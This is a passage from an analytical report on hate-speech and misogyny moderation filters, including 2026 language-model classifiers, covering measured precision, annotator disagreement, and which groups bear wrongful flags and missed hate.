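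All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such overlaps. In 24 of the 26, the models had flagged abuse that attacks no protected group, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck counts this as non-hateful, so these errors come from different definitions of hate. A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily remove them, at least for MiniMax, which reported a confidence of 0.9 or more in 84% of its mistakes.

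### Hateful sentences about women

Misses depended much more on which group was named. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. GLM's gap was 1.6 points, and MiniMax's was 0.6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often.

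A recall gap like this hardly affects precision. If a filter has a 1% false positive rate and the category has 1% prevalence, a drop in recall from 99% to 91% lowers precision only from 50.0% to 47.9%.

The models' reasons suggest that they missed some attacks on women because they read them as personal rather than as attacks on a group. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate based on gender identity, but it passed the same sentence about women, which it described as "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". On 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women and caught other versions. For 22 of these, its reason for the miss described the attack as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while its reason for at least one correct answer cited the group's protected status. The same was true of 9 of 16 such templates for DeepSeek and 4 of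 6 for GLM. MiniMax had only two such misses, and neither fit the pattern.

Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. They also classified the reasons by searching for specific phrases, and the phrases that counted as personal included "toward a woman" but apparently no equivalent for a trans person or an immigrant. This could exaggerate the contrast in these figures, although the examples they quote are clear enough.

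Swapping group terms is also not always a fair test. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the trait. GLM classified a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, and the same threat to "that trans person" as hate. That distinction is defensible because HateCheck defines hate as abuse of people for belonging to a group, although the threat would break almost any service's rules on violence. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is harder to defend because the sentence targets women as a group.

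Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, but the intervals include reductions of about four points. The definition may therefore have helped somewhat, though it clearly didn't close Hy4's gap.

It also widened Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had caught before, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. Twitch's filter definitions also leave out immigration status, so a model that applied them this literally would probably miss the same kind of hate.

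The researchers call the gap for women structural because Röttger and colleagues had found something similar years earlier. That word seems too strong. One of the 2020 research classifiers did misclassify sentences about women roughly twice as often as those about other groups, but Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group. In 2026, MiniMax had almost no gap, so some developers have evidently avoided the problem.

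### Which differences follow the name

For the 2026 models, the group's name explains most of the extra misses on women but little of the difference in false positives. The large gap in false positives for Black people came mainly from reclaimed slurs, and false positives about gay people were also concentrated in reclaimed slurs and words with a second meaning. In the 2024 commercial services, the word "gay" alone raised scores, but much else depended on the surrounding text.

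This evidence is limited because HateCheck's sentences average nine words and have no conversation around them. They have also been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Because these models and services were classifying hate in general, the results can't show whether a misogyny filter confuses misogyny with racism.

The mix of language affects false positive rates in real use as well as in tests. GLM flagged 13 of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people, or 10.4%, which implies a total of about 125. Of these, 19 contain reclaimed slurs. GLM flagged 8 of those 19 and 5 of the other 106, so without the reclaimed slurs its false positive rate would have been 4.7%. In a chat where half of the harmless messages about Black people contained a reclaimed slur, the rate would be about 23%, even if the model treated every group's name identically. Balancing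 the names in the training data wouldn't lower that figure. The model would have to learn to recognize when the slur is friendly, which often depends on who is speaking to whom.

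## How disputed definitions change measured precision

A filter's precision is the share of its flags that match reference labels assigned by people. If people disagree about what a category includes, the filter's measured precision depends on who labels the content. Most people can recognize pornography, but they often disagree about whether a joke is sexist. A sexism filter therefore tends to have lower measured precision than a pornography filter, even if each applies its own definition equally well.

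### One filter, two reviewers

Suppose a misogyny filter flags 100 posts. One reviewer counts any abuse that contains a sexist slur as misogyny and finds that 90 of the flags are right. Another counts only attacks on women and finds that 70 are right. The filter's measured precision is therefore 90% under the first definition and 70% under the second.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove the need to decide when a flag counts as correct. Suppose a filter flags 100 posts. One reviewer accepts 90 of the flags, and a second accepts only 70 of those 90. If a flag is correct only when both reviewers accept it, precision is 70%. If one reviewer is enough, it is 90%. If a third reviewer breaks ties, it falls between the two, depending on that reviewer's definition.

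For *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts labeled each of 450 Swedish posts. At least one expert found hate speech in 288 posts, and all of a post's experts found it in 172. A filter that flagged exactly those 288 posts would have 100% precision if one expert's vote were enough to count a post as hate speech, but 59.7% if the vote had to be unanimous.

Written instructions can matter as much. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) instructs annotators to label abuse that contains a gendered slur as sexist, such as "Don't be such a bitch". The hypothetical filter that flagged every use of "bitch" had a precision of 30%. Of its 1,000 flags, 200 were for attacks over race, sexuality or disability. Under these instructions, those attacks would arguably count as sexist too, which would raise the filter's precision to 50%.

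### Bluesky's "intolerant" and "rude" labels

Any-violation precision on Bluesky, 83.7% overall, ranged from 100% for "porn" to 50.9% for "rude" in the audit by Singh and colleagues.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Precision | Original posts only | Replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual-figurative (sexual art) | People | 95.5% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Nudity | Software | 93.7% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
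| Self-harm | Software | 91.9% | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Threat | People | 89.2% | 81.2% | 90.5% |
| Sexual | Software | 85.6% | 88.4% | 68.8% |
| Graphic media | Software | 80.2% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Intolerant | People | 66.7% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| Rude | People | 50.9% | 66.7% | 50.5% |

Each label's precision is based on only 111 or 112 posts. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[precision × (1 − precision) ÷ number of posts]

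For "intolerant", this gives 1.96 × √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 111), or about 9 percentage points, so the range is roughly 58% to 75%. The 16-point gap between "intolerant" and "rude" has a margin of about 13 points, so it is probably real but could be small. The gap between "intolerant" and "porn" is far too large to be due to chance. These margins account only for which posts were sampled, and different annotators could change the figures further.

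The low precision for "intolerant" and "rude" could be due to careless moderators, since people apply these labels, or to annotators seeing replies out of context. Precision was lower for replies (71.5%) than for original posts (90.9%), but most of that gap arises because pornographic posts are usually original posts and rude posts are usually replies. For "intolerant", precision was slightly higher for replies, but the sample included only 23 original posts, so the difference could easily be chance.

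The "threat" label had a precision of 89.2%, even though human moderators also apply it and 86% of the sampled posts were replies. Human moderation and missing context therefore don't seem to be enough to explain the low figures for other labels. People probably agree more about what counts as a threat than about what counts as intolerant or rude.

The audit's question may also have lowered the measured precision for "rude", because the published figure counts only unsafe posts as correct, and a post can be rude without being unsafe. The annotators also chose a label for each post they considered unsafe, so the team could calculate strict precision from its data.

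The two main annotators agreed on 91.35% of the audit's 2,000 posts. This figure is a poor measure of their agreement about "intolerant", because half of the posts were chosen at random and nearly all of those were harmless. Singh and colleagues write that the annotators disagreed substantially over labels such as "rude" and "intolerant".

Bluesky's moderators may classify abuse of women differently from abuse of other protected groups. Singh and colleagues found a cluster of misogynistic slurs under the label "rude" but describe none under "intolerant", the label meant for discrimination against protected groups. Moderators seem to treat at least some abuse of women as rudeness, much as some of the 2026 language models treated it as personal dislike.

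### Whether people agree less about misogyny than about racism

In *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), the same eight gender studies students labeled racist, homophobic, ableist and sexist abuse in 6,837 messages that people had sent to three chatbots. At least three students judged each message. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.96 for racism, 0.83 for homophobia, 0.73 for ableism and 0.63 for sexism.

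Part of the disagreement was over whether sexual harassment is sexist. Some students considered all of it sexist, while others didn't, and only about 22% of the messages labeled as harassment were also labeled as sexist. A policy that put both in one category might improve agreement. The racist messages were also more blatant than the sexist ones. The students rated 7% of them as mild, compared with 17% of the sexist messages. Racism made up less than 1% of the data, so the score of 0.96 may reflect a small number of easy cases.

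An older dataset shows the same pattern. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) labeled 16,914 tweets and asked a gender studies student to review their labels. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. The dataset had more sexist tweets than racist ones (3,383 and 1,972), but this explains only part of the difference. If the other 15% of disagreements were about racism, there were about 3.3 times as many disagreements per sexist tweet as per racist tweet.

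One dispute was over a tweet that told a cooking show contestant, "It's not just you, Kat". Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, but the reviewer thought it was about how hard the other contestants had worked. A filter that flagged this tweet would have a true positive under the researchers' labels but a false positive under the reviewer's.

The comparison between racism and sexism isn't entirely fair, because only nine users sent all the racist tweets, while 613 sent the sexist ones. Tweets by so few people are likely to resemble one another, which makes the racist tweets easier to label consistently.

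Annotators can agree closely on what counts as misogyny. *Let-Mi* (2021), a dataset of Arabic tweets from the Levant, reports an alpha of 0.829 for misogyny. Its two female annotators agreed with each other slightly more than either did with the male annotator. Agreement on categories of misogyny is harder to reach. *Divided by discipline?* notes that having many categories can reduce agreement. In *BiaSWE*, the experts all chose the same category for only 93 of the 185 posts that more than one of them had categorized.

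Comparing agreement scores across datasets is also risky, because the scores can be calculated in different ways. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) reports scores of both 0.23, which looks terrible, and 0.67, which looks decent, for the same labels on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network. The higher score means that pairs of annotators gave the same label about 84% of the time. The lower score subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when hateful posts are rare, because two people who almost always answer "not hateful" will usually agree. Comparing the lower score for one category with the higher score for another could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

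The boundary of misogyny is probably more disputed than that of racism, but the evidence comes from a few datasets in which the racism was unusually blatant or repetitive. The disputes are mainly about moderate cases. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* had women and men rate 400 statements about women, and the two groups rated the extreme ones consistently. People would therefore disagree less about the precision of a misogyny filter that flagged only extreme statements, though it would miss a lot.

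### Stereotypes about the groups in a post

Annotators' views of a group can also affect how much they disagree. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of each of eight groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, on traits including intelligence. The participants then judged 56 posts about those groups. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every post.

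People disagreed with others more about posts that mentioned groups they considered less competent. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, went with about 25% lower odds of disagreement. It also went with 3% more hate labels, so people were slightly quicker to see hate against groups they respected. (The formula printed for disagreement in this experiment actually counts agreement, presumably by mistake.)

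For the Gab posts, the researchers used a different formula and measured how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in a model of English built from Wikipedia. Trained annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with weaker associations. The researchers then trained three kinds of classifiers on the annotators' majority votes, and all three made more false positives on posts about those groups.

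Davani and colleagues conclude that the classifiers reflect social stereotypes. They may be right, but disputed labels could produce the same pattern. If only one of three annotators considers a post hateful, the majority label is "not hateful", and flagging the post counts as a false positive. Such posts are more common for groups that annotators disagree about, so a classifier would appear to make more mistakes about those groups even if it treated every group alike. The groups with weaker associations may also be the ones that Gab users attack most, which would train a classifier to treat any mention of them as a sign of hate.

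### How seven systems differ by target group

Developers build their own definitions of hate into moderation systems, whether or not they write them down. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They inserted the names of 125 groups into the same 7,668 hateful sentences and collected scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the average score and the standard deviation (how widely the scores vary) for eight of their twelve kinds of groups.

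| Kind of group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.822 | 0.194 |
| Gender | 0.769 | 0.223 |
| Race | 0.786 | 0.231 |
| Religion | 0.737 | 0.246 |
| Disability | 0.719 | 0.252 |
| Class | 0.576 | 0.296 |
| Interest groups, such as animal rights activists | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| Education | 0.557 | 0.311 |

Scores were most consistent for sexual orientation, gender and race, and least consistent for education, interest groups and class. This makes sense because most hate policies cover the first three, while few mention education. Mistral's moderation service gave sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.943, while OpenAI's gave the same sentences 0.417.

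Two features of the scores exaggerate the contrast. Scores have less room to vary when most are close to 1, as they are for sexual orientation. Scores also don't translate directly into decisions. OpenAI's service appears to flag sentences that score above 0.40, and Mistral's those above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more.

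The consistent scores for gender come from sentences that are blunt generalizations of the form "All [group] are", followed by an insult. None of them is comparable to the tweet to Kat, so they don't test the cases of sexism that people disagree about.

Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences, where the definition determines what counts as a false positive. One pattern was "All [slur] are great people." With anti-Black slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those from OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's high scores were right under a policy that forbids the slur itself, but would produce false positives under one that forbids only hostility. Mistral's moderation service gave praise of white nationalists a score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. Policies might also differ on whether praise for a hate group is hateful.

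### Who sits in the pool of raters

If people hold different definitions, the choice of raters affects what counts as a correct flag. In *Whose Judgments Count*, Chen and Lee (2026) analyzed about 500,000 ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters scored each comment's toxicity and said that it should stay up, that it should come down, or that the decision depended on the context.

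With other characteristics held constant, women wanted to remove 33% of comments and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian raters, 35% for Black raters and 33% for Hispanic raters, all higher than for white raters. Lesbian, gay and bisexual raters wanted to remove 33%, compared with 31% for everyone else. A filter that flagged every comment would therefore have a precision of about 33% by women's judgments and 30% by men's. These differences are fairly small, so a rater's identity probably explains only a small part of the disagreement over individual comments.

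The researchers then simulated moderation by teams of 20 raters. For each comment, they used one team member's recorded judgment to decide whether to remove it, then calculated how much the removals reduced toxicity as rated by each group. As men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. The reduction for LGB people exceeded that for other users only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the team.

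The team also simulated four more realistic pools, including one that matched the US population and one based on surveys of Reddit moderators, who are mostly men. In all four, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction for LGB users was between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for others. Matching the pool to the population didn't equalize the results, because members of a minority group still made only a minority of the decisions.

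The single-judge design could exaggerate these effects. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who removed it might also have supplied one of the few toxicity ratings from their group. People tend to remove what they find toxic, so part of the group's benefit would come from this overlap. But the pattern persisted when five people voted on each comment, with a model estimating most of the votes. Under that rule, LGB people had to make up about 70% of the pool to match others, and Black people about 60% to match white people.

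Chen and Lee measured how toxic Black raters found the remaining comments, regardless of whom those comments attacked. The raters were online workers giving their own opinions rather than moderators applying a policy, and the dataset was designed to include many comments that people disagree about.

### Noise to average away, or values to report

Researchers usually combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) points out that this assumes every item has a single correct label. Under that assumption, disagreement is noise that averages out with enough raters.

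If p is a filter's precision under a settled definition, and each reference label has a chance e of being wrong, then:

measured precision = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

Random labeling errors pull a filter's measured precision toward 50%. A filter with a true precision of 95% would score 93.2% if 2% of the labels were wrong and 77% if 20% were wrong. Errors can also raise the score: with 20% of labels wrong, a filter with a true precision of 30% would score 38%. Labeling each post by majority vote reduces the distortion. If each rater makes independent errors 20% of the time, the filter with 95% true precision would score about 86% with three raters per post and 90% with five.

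When raters disagree because they hold different values, a majority vote reflects the definition that most of them hold. The filter discussed earlier was right on 90 of 100 flags by a broad definition of misogyny and on 70 by a narrow one. If 60% of possible raters hold the narrow definition, a large panel that votes on each post will put the filter's precision close to 70%. If 60% hold the broad definition instead, the result will be close to 90%. A larger panel makes the figure more stable, but it doesn't show which definition is right.

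The alternative is to keep every rater's judgment and report how the raters divide. This can change which system looks best. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes sexism-detection contests in which the top team on single labels ranked 14th to 16th when the organizers compared its results with the spread of raters' answers. A system can predict the majority's answer well without accurately predicting how many people will disagree.

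Some disagreements over labels are noise, and others reflect different values. In the experiment on stereotypes, 371 of the original 1,228 participants failed basic comprehension checks on the definition of hate speech, so their answers are better described as noise. But the students who labeled the chatbot messages still disagreed about sexism after three rounds of discussing difficult examples and refining their guidelines. Women in Chen and Lee's data wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they didn't rate the comments as more toxic. That looks like a disagreement about what moderators should do, which more training wouldn't necessarily resolve.

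A service can take such differences seriously without giving every opinion equal weight. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* found a strong relationship between how hateful people considered a statement about women and whether they agreed with it. Presumably, people see less hate in claims they believe, so a service that wants to protect women has good reason not to let people who agree with hateful claims about women define misogyny.

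A service has to enforce one definition, and annotators who follow that definition closely can measure whether its filter applies it. Researchers can then ask a wider group how many of the flags they would dispute. For the filter with two reviewers, researchers could report precision as 70% and 90%, with the definition used for each, rather than as an average of 80%, which is correct under neither definition.

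## Who bears the errors of a filter

A filter will make errors whichever definition the service enforces. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which does not show whose posts the filter wrongly flagged or how many harmless posts those people wrote. A filter with high precision can therefore wrongly flag a larger share of a group's harmless posts than a filter with low precision.

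### From an error to a person

Hate speech that a filter misses mainly harms the group it targets, and the harm depends on how many of the group's members read it. Recall gives every hateful post equal weight, so a missed post with five readers lowers it as much as one with 50,000.

A filter can wrongly flag posts by people outside the group it protects. Suppose a misogyny filter wrongly flags three posts containing the word "bitch", one by a woman teasing a friend, one by a gay man describing himself, and one by a straight man complaining about his tax return. Each error lowers precision equally, but only the first silences a woman. Two misogyny filters with the same precision can therefore differ in whether their errors fall mostly on the women they are meant to protect or on other people.

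Flagging a post under the wrong category can cause harm even when the post deserved removal. If a service tells someone that their anti-Muslim post broke the rule on misogyny, they can truthfully reply that it didn't, and a reviewer who checks only that rule might restore the post.

Wrong labels also distort a service's figures on hate. The next table covers the same invented chat with four filters, after moderators have released the harmless messages.

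| Category | Hateful messages in the chat | Hateful messages under the filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 1,000 (33%) | 900 (38%) |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 1,200 (40%) | 800 (34%) |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 500 (17%) | 480 (21%) |
| Disability | 300 (10%) | 160 (7%) |

Hate about race, ethnicity and religion is more common than misogyny, but the filters label misogyny most often. Wrong labels cause this reversal, since the race filter has 720 correct flags and the misogyny filter has 600. A message flagged by two filters is counted under both. A service that used the label counts to decide which filter to improve could give too little protection to people attacked over race or religion.

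### Why precision doesn't measure burden

A group's burden from wrong flags is the share of its members' harmless posts that a filter removes. This is a false positive rate for posts *by* the group, while most rates in earlier sections were for posts *about* a group. The following example assumes that every wrong flag is on a harmless post and leads to its removal.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
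| Flags | 10,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 250 |
| Harmless posts by members of the protected group | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of those posts removed, if members wrote all the wrongly flagged posts | 0.1% | 0.0125% |

Filter A is far more precise, but a harmless post in its group is eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because the filter makes four times as many wrong flags among half as many harmless posts.

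The result depends heavily on who wrote the wrongly flagged posts:

burden = flags × (1 − precision) × members' share of the wrong flags ÷ members' harmless posts

If members wrote only 10% of the posts that filter A wrongly flagged, its burden on them falls to 0.01%. That is slightly less than filter B's, if members still wrote all the posts that B wrongly flagged. The two burdens are equal when members' share of A's wrong flags is 12.5%. An auditor who knows both filters' precision but not who wrote the posts can't tell which group has more to complain about. (Whether an unequal burden is also unjust is a further question.)

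An average can also hide how unevenly errors fall within a group. If filter A's group has 50,000 members and the filter wrongly flags 1,000 of their posts, each from a different person, 2% of the group lose a post. If all 1,000 posts come from 100 performers who often use a reclaimed slur, they lose ten posts each, which on many services could put their accounts at risk.

Counting missed hate can reverse the comparison between the filters. Suppose filter A catches 90% of the hate against its group and filter B catches 10%. Filter A's 9,000 correct flags then come from 10,000 hateful posts, so it misses 1,000. Filter B's 250 correct flags come from 2,500 hateful posts, so it misses 2,250. If the two groups are the same size and read posts at the same rate, members of B's group see more than twice as much missed hate. Filter B rarely silences members of its group, mainly because it flags so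 few posts.

### Harmless text about nine groups

Research often identifies whom a post is about but not who wrote it. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024), Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues tested text about nine groups: women, men, white people, non-white people, Christians, members of other religions, LGBT people, straight people and disabled people. They sent more than 570,000 texts through Perspective, the moderation services of Google and OpenAI, and two language models prompted to moderate, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama Guard 2.

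For services that return a yes or no, their measure is a ratio:

speech suppression = false positive rate on texts about the group ÷ false positive rate on all texts

If a service wrongly flags 20% of all harmless texts and 40% of the harmless texts about Muslims, its speech suppression for Muslims is 2. For services that return scores, the researchers divided the median score of harmless texts about the group by the median for all harmless texts.

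The next table shows the group with the highest ratio on each service. The short texts are mostly online comments and tweets, and the longer ones are mostly plots of films and television episodes.

| Service | Type of result | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Scores | 1.21 (non-Christian religions) | 3.50 (non-Christian religions) |
| Perspective | Scores | 1.58 (LGBT people) | 1.20 (non-Christian religions) |
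| OpenAI | Scores | 3.37 (non-Christian religions) | 2.16 (women) |
| OpenAI | Flags | 2.19 (non-Christian religions) | 6.44 (men) |
| Llama Guard 2 | Flags | 2.33 (white people) | 1.79 (non-Christian religions) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Flags | 1.97 (white people) | 3.10 (men) |

Anigboro and colleagues conclude that services suppress speech related to most identity groups, except Christians and straight people, more than other speech. However, some of the most extreme ratios are doubtful.

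The figure of 6.44 for men may largely reflect swearing. In several collections, the researchers identified texts about men by searching for words that included "motherfucker", "dick" and "prick". More than half of the longer texts about men came from one of those collections. A service that flags crude language would therefore seem to suppress speech about men. The researchers also warn that their tagging was least accurate for men.

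Google's 3.50 has a different weakness. Its service scores text on 16 subjects, including politics, finance, and "religion and belief", and the researchers' formula uses the highest score. A gentle film about a rabbi could get a high score because it is about religion. A ratio of medians can also look alarming when both medians are low. If the median is 0.02 for all harmless texts and 0.07 for one group's, the ratio is 3.5, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass a text with either score.

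The result for non-Christian religions is stronger because it also appears in actual flags from OpenAI and Llama Guard. It still doesn't show how a hate filter performs, because the services also screened for violence and sexual content, and the researchers used age ratings to decide which plots were harmless. If a service flagged the plot of a family film about Jewish refugees for mentioning a killing, the flag would count as suppression of non-Christian speech.

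The researchers assigned texts to groups by wording, existing labels, or sources such as Wikipedia's lists of films, and did not identify the writers. A plot summary of a film about lesbians counts as LGBT speech even if a straight man wrote it. The researchers did not test whether people write mostly about their own group, but where they do, the study is a reasonable guide to who bears the errors.

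### Accounts of racism

Posts about personal experience tie the subject more closely to the author. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) had access to millions of posts from neighborhood-based social media and compared posts disclosing racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both algorithms and human users were more likely to censor the posts about discrimination.

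The comparison group makes this more convincing, because complaints of any kind tend to contain angry or unpleasant language. Quotation could still explain the error, since someone describing racist abuse may quote it, and filters have often mistaken quoted hate for hate. That wouldn't reduce the burden on people who have suffered racist abuse, because they have the most reason to quote it.

Lee and colleagues later found that five widely used moderation algorithms, including language models, disproportionately flagged posts by people describing racism against them. Human users also flagged these posts disproportionately, so sending them for human review wouldn't necessarily correct the filter's errors. Changing how the platform's guidelines framed the issue reduced silencing by users across the political spectrum.

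Wrong flags can affect readers too. In Lee's experiments, even third parties who saw the censorship felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A count of removed posts does not measure this effect.

### Dialect as a clue to the author

Older studies used dialect to estimate who wrote a post. Sap and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two collections of annotated tweets. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets by African American authors, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased*.

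The team also tested larger collections. According to a Vox report quoted in Mozilla's *AI trained to identify hate speech*, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as other tweets, and 2.2 times as likely to flag tweets in African American English. The lower ratio comes closer to a comparison by author because it covers people who identified themselves as African American, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) explains. It makes sense that this ratio is lower, since Black authors don't write every tweet in that dialect.

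These ratios compare how often the classifiers flagged tweets of any kind, harmful or harmless, so they are not false positive rates. The 46% covers only tweets that annotators considered inoffensive.

The annotators' labels were part of the problem. The University of Washington's Allen School (2019) reports that people rated 55% of tweets offensive when they had no background information, but 44% when they knew the author's dialect and race. If the better-informed ratings were right, at least a fifth of the original "offensive" labels were wrong. Scoring a classifier against those labels would count some wrongly flagged tweets as correct, so its measured false positive rate could understate how often it wrongly flags Black authors' tweets.

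Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets. With every collection, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for an author's race. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes a model that estimates dialect from a tweet's words. Its developers trained it on 60 million tweets and inferred dialect from where people tweeted. A white teenager who imitates African American English could therefore count as a Black author, while a Black journalist writing standard English would not. All these classifiers are also old, so the ratios can't be applied to the language models that services might use now.

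### When the author is known

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used a popular toxicity-scoring service to rate tweets by prominent American drag queens, so they didn't need to infer who the writers were. Sabadin and colleagues recount that a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The service apparently scored playful insults as if they were sincere. Drag queens often trade such insults, which linguists call "mock impoliteness", partly to help one another cope with hostility.

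This comparison shows that the scores measured hostility poorly, but it doesn't give a false positive rate for drag queens. White nationalists can express vicious ideas in polite language, so their low scores may be errors as much as the drag queens' high scores are.

Whether a flag is correct can also depend on who wrote the post. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports that people judged 15.5% of posts containing slurs harmful when the author belonged to the relevant group, and 82.4% when the author did not. If a filter flagged all of these posts, those percentages would be its precision for each set of authors. An overall precision figure would depend on the mix of authors and describe neither set well. The language models in the study overwhelmingly mistook reclaimed slurs for harmful speech.

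The problem may extend beyond slurs. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research by Dorn which found that moderation algorithms often flagged posts by non-binary users of X (formerly Twitter) as more toxic than other people's, even when the posts were harmless.

### Asking people what they lost

For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 social media users about their gender, race and politics, and whether a site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among trans people, 46% reported losing content, compared with 26% of cisgender people. Among Black people, 16% reported losing an account, compared with 10% of white people. Conservatives also reported more removals than moderates, with 34% reporting lost content compared with 25% of moderates.

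Some groups may break the rules more often, so these rates alone don't show that a site made mistakes. The researchers therefore asked 207 trans, Black or conservative people what the sites had removed. Conservatives were more likely than the others to describe misinformation, hate speech or offensive material. Trans people more often described posts about being trans or queer, and posts that a site had removed as "adult" although they followed its rules. Black participants more often described posts about racism or racial justice.

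This suggests that false positives explain more of the removals among trans and Black users than among conservatives. But the researchers relied on participants' descriptions because they couldn't see the posts or confirm that a site had removed them. They also couldn't distinguish removals by filters from removals by human moderators. In 68% of cases, participants believed the platform itself had removed their content, but a platform can use software, staff or both.

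*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 British TikTok users who had posted at least once. Disabled people reported more removals than others, even after the researchers accounted for whether they had posted on any of 13 controversial subjects. This adjustment is crude because it ignores how often people posted and what they said, and only 73 respondents were disabled. Many of the removals were unrelated to hate, and respondents mentioned copyright, drugs and unwarranted concerns about children's safety.

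Black TikTok users (11.1%) reported removals about as often as white users (12.3%). Haimson and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference by race in removed content, as opposed to removed accounts. Neither survey supports the claim that sites remove more posts by Black people, but both had too few Black participants to rule out a modest difference.

People can report only the removals they notice. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022), who studied marginalized users of Twitch and Reddit in *(In)visible moderation*, point out that the processes behind removals are largely invisible, which makes bias difficult to assess. Suppression is even harder to observe than removal. On TikTok, 20% of Black respondents and 12.5% of white respondents believed that the service had limited the reach of their posts. A filter could have caused the low reach, but so could a recommendation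 system or an uninteresting video.

To properly measure which groups bear a filter's errors, researchers need to know the author's group, whether the post was harmless, and whether the filter flagged it. The studies usually lack at least one of these.

| Study | Author's group | Evidence that posts were harmless | Evidence of a filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anigboro and colleagues | Unknown; the researchers identified only the subject | Labels and age ratings | Direct test |
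| Lee | Inferred from the author's story | Comparison with other negative posts | Direct test |
| Sap and colleagues, ratio of 1.5 | Stated by the author | None for this ratio | Direct test |
| Davidson and colleagues | Inferred from dialect | Comparison between dialects | Direct test |
| Dias Oliva and colleagues | Publicly known | Comparison with white nationalists | Toxicity scores |
| *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* | Specified for the posts | Human judgments | Direct test |
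| Haimson and colleagues | Stated by the author | The author's description | None |
| Ungless and colleagues | Stated by the author | The author's description | None |

The study of slurs comes closest, but it covers only posts in which people use slurs, so it can't show what share of a group's ordinary posts a filter removes. A service could measure this share by recruiting volunteers who state their group and let reviewers check both their flagged posts and a sample of the rest. Without such data, the calculation for filters A and B remains hypothetical.

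### Groups that suffer both errors

A filter can wrongly silence a group and also fail to protect it. Glitch, a Black feminist digital rights charity in the UK, told Ofcom that moderation tools frequently fail to recognize explicitly racist content while over-censoring Black women's bodies and perspectives. The charity gave no figures, but it is plausible that both failures occur together. Davidson and colleagues warned that biased classifiers could discriminate against the same groups that abuse often targets.

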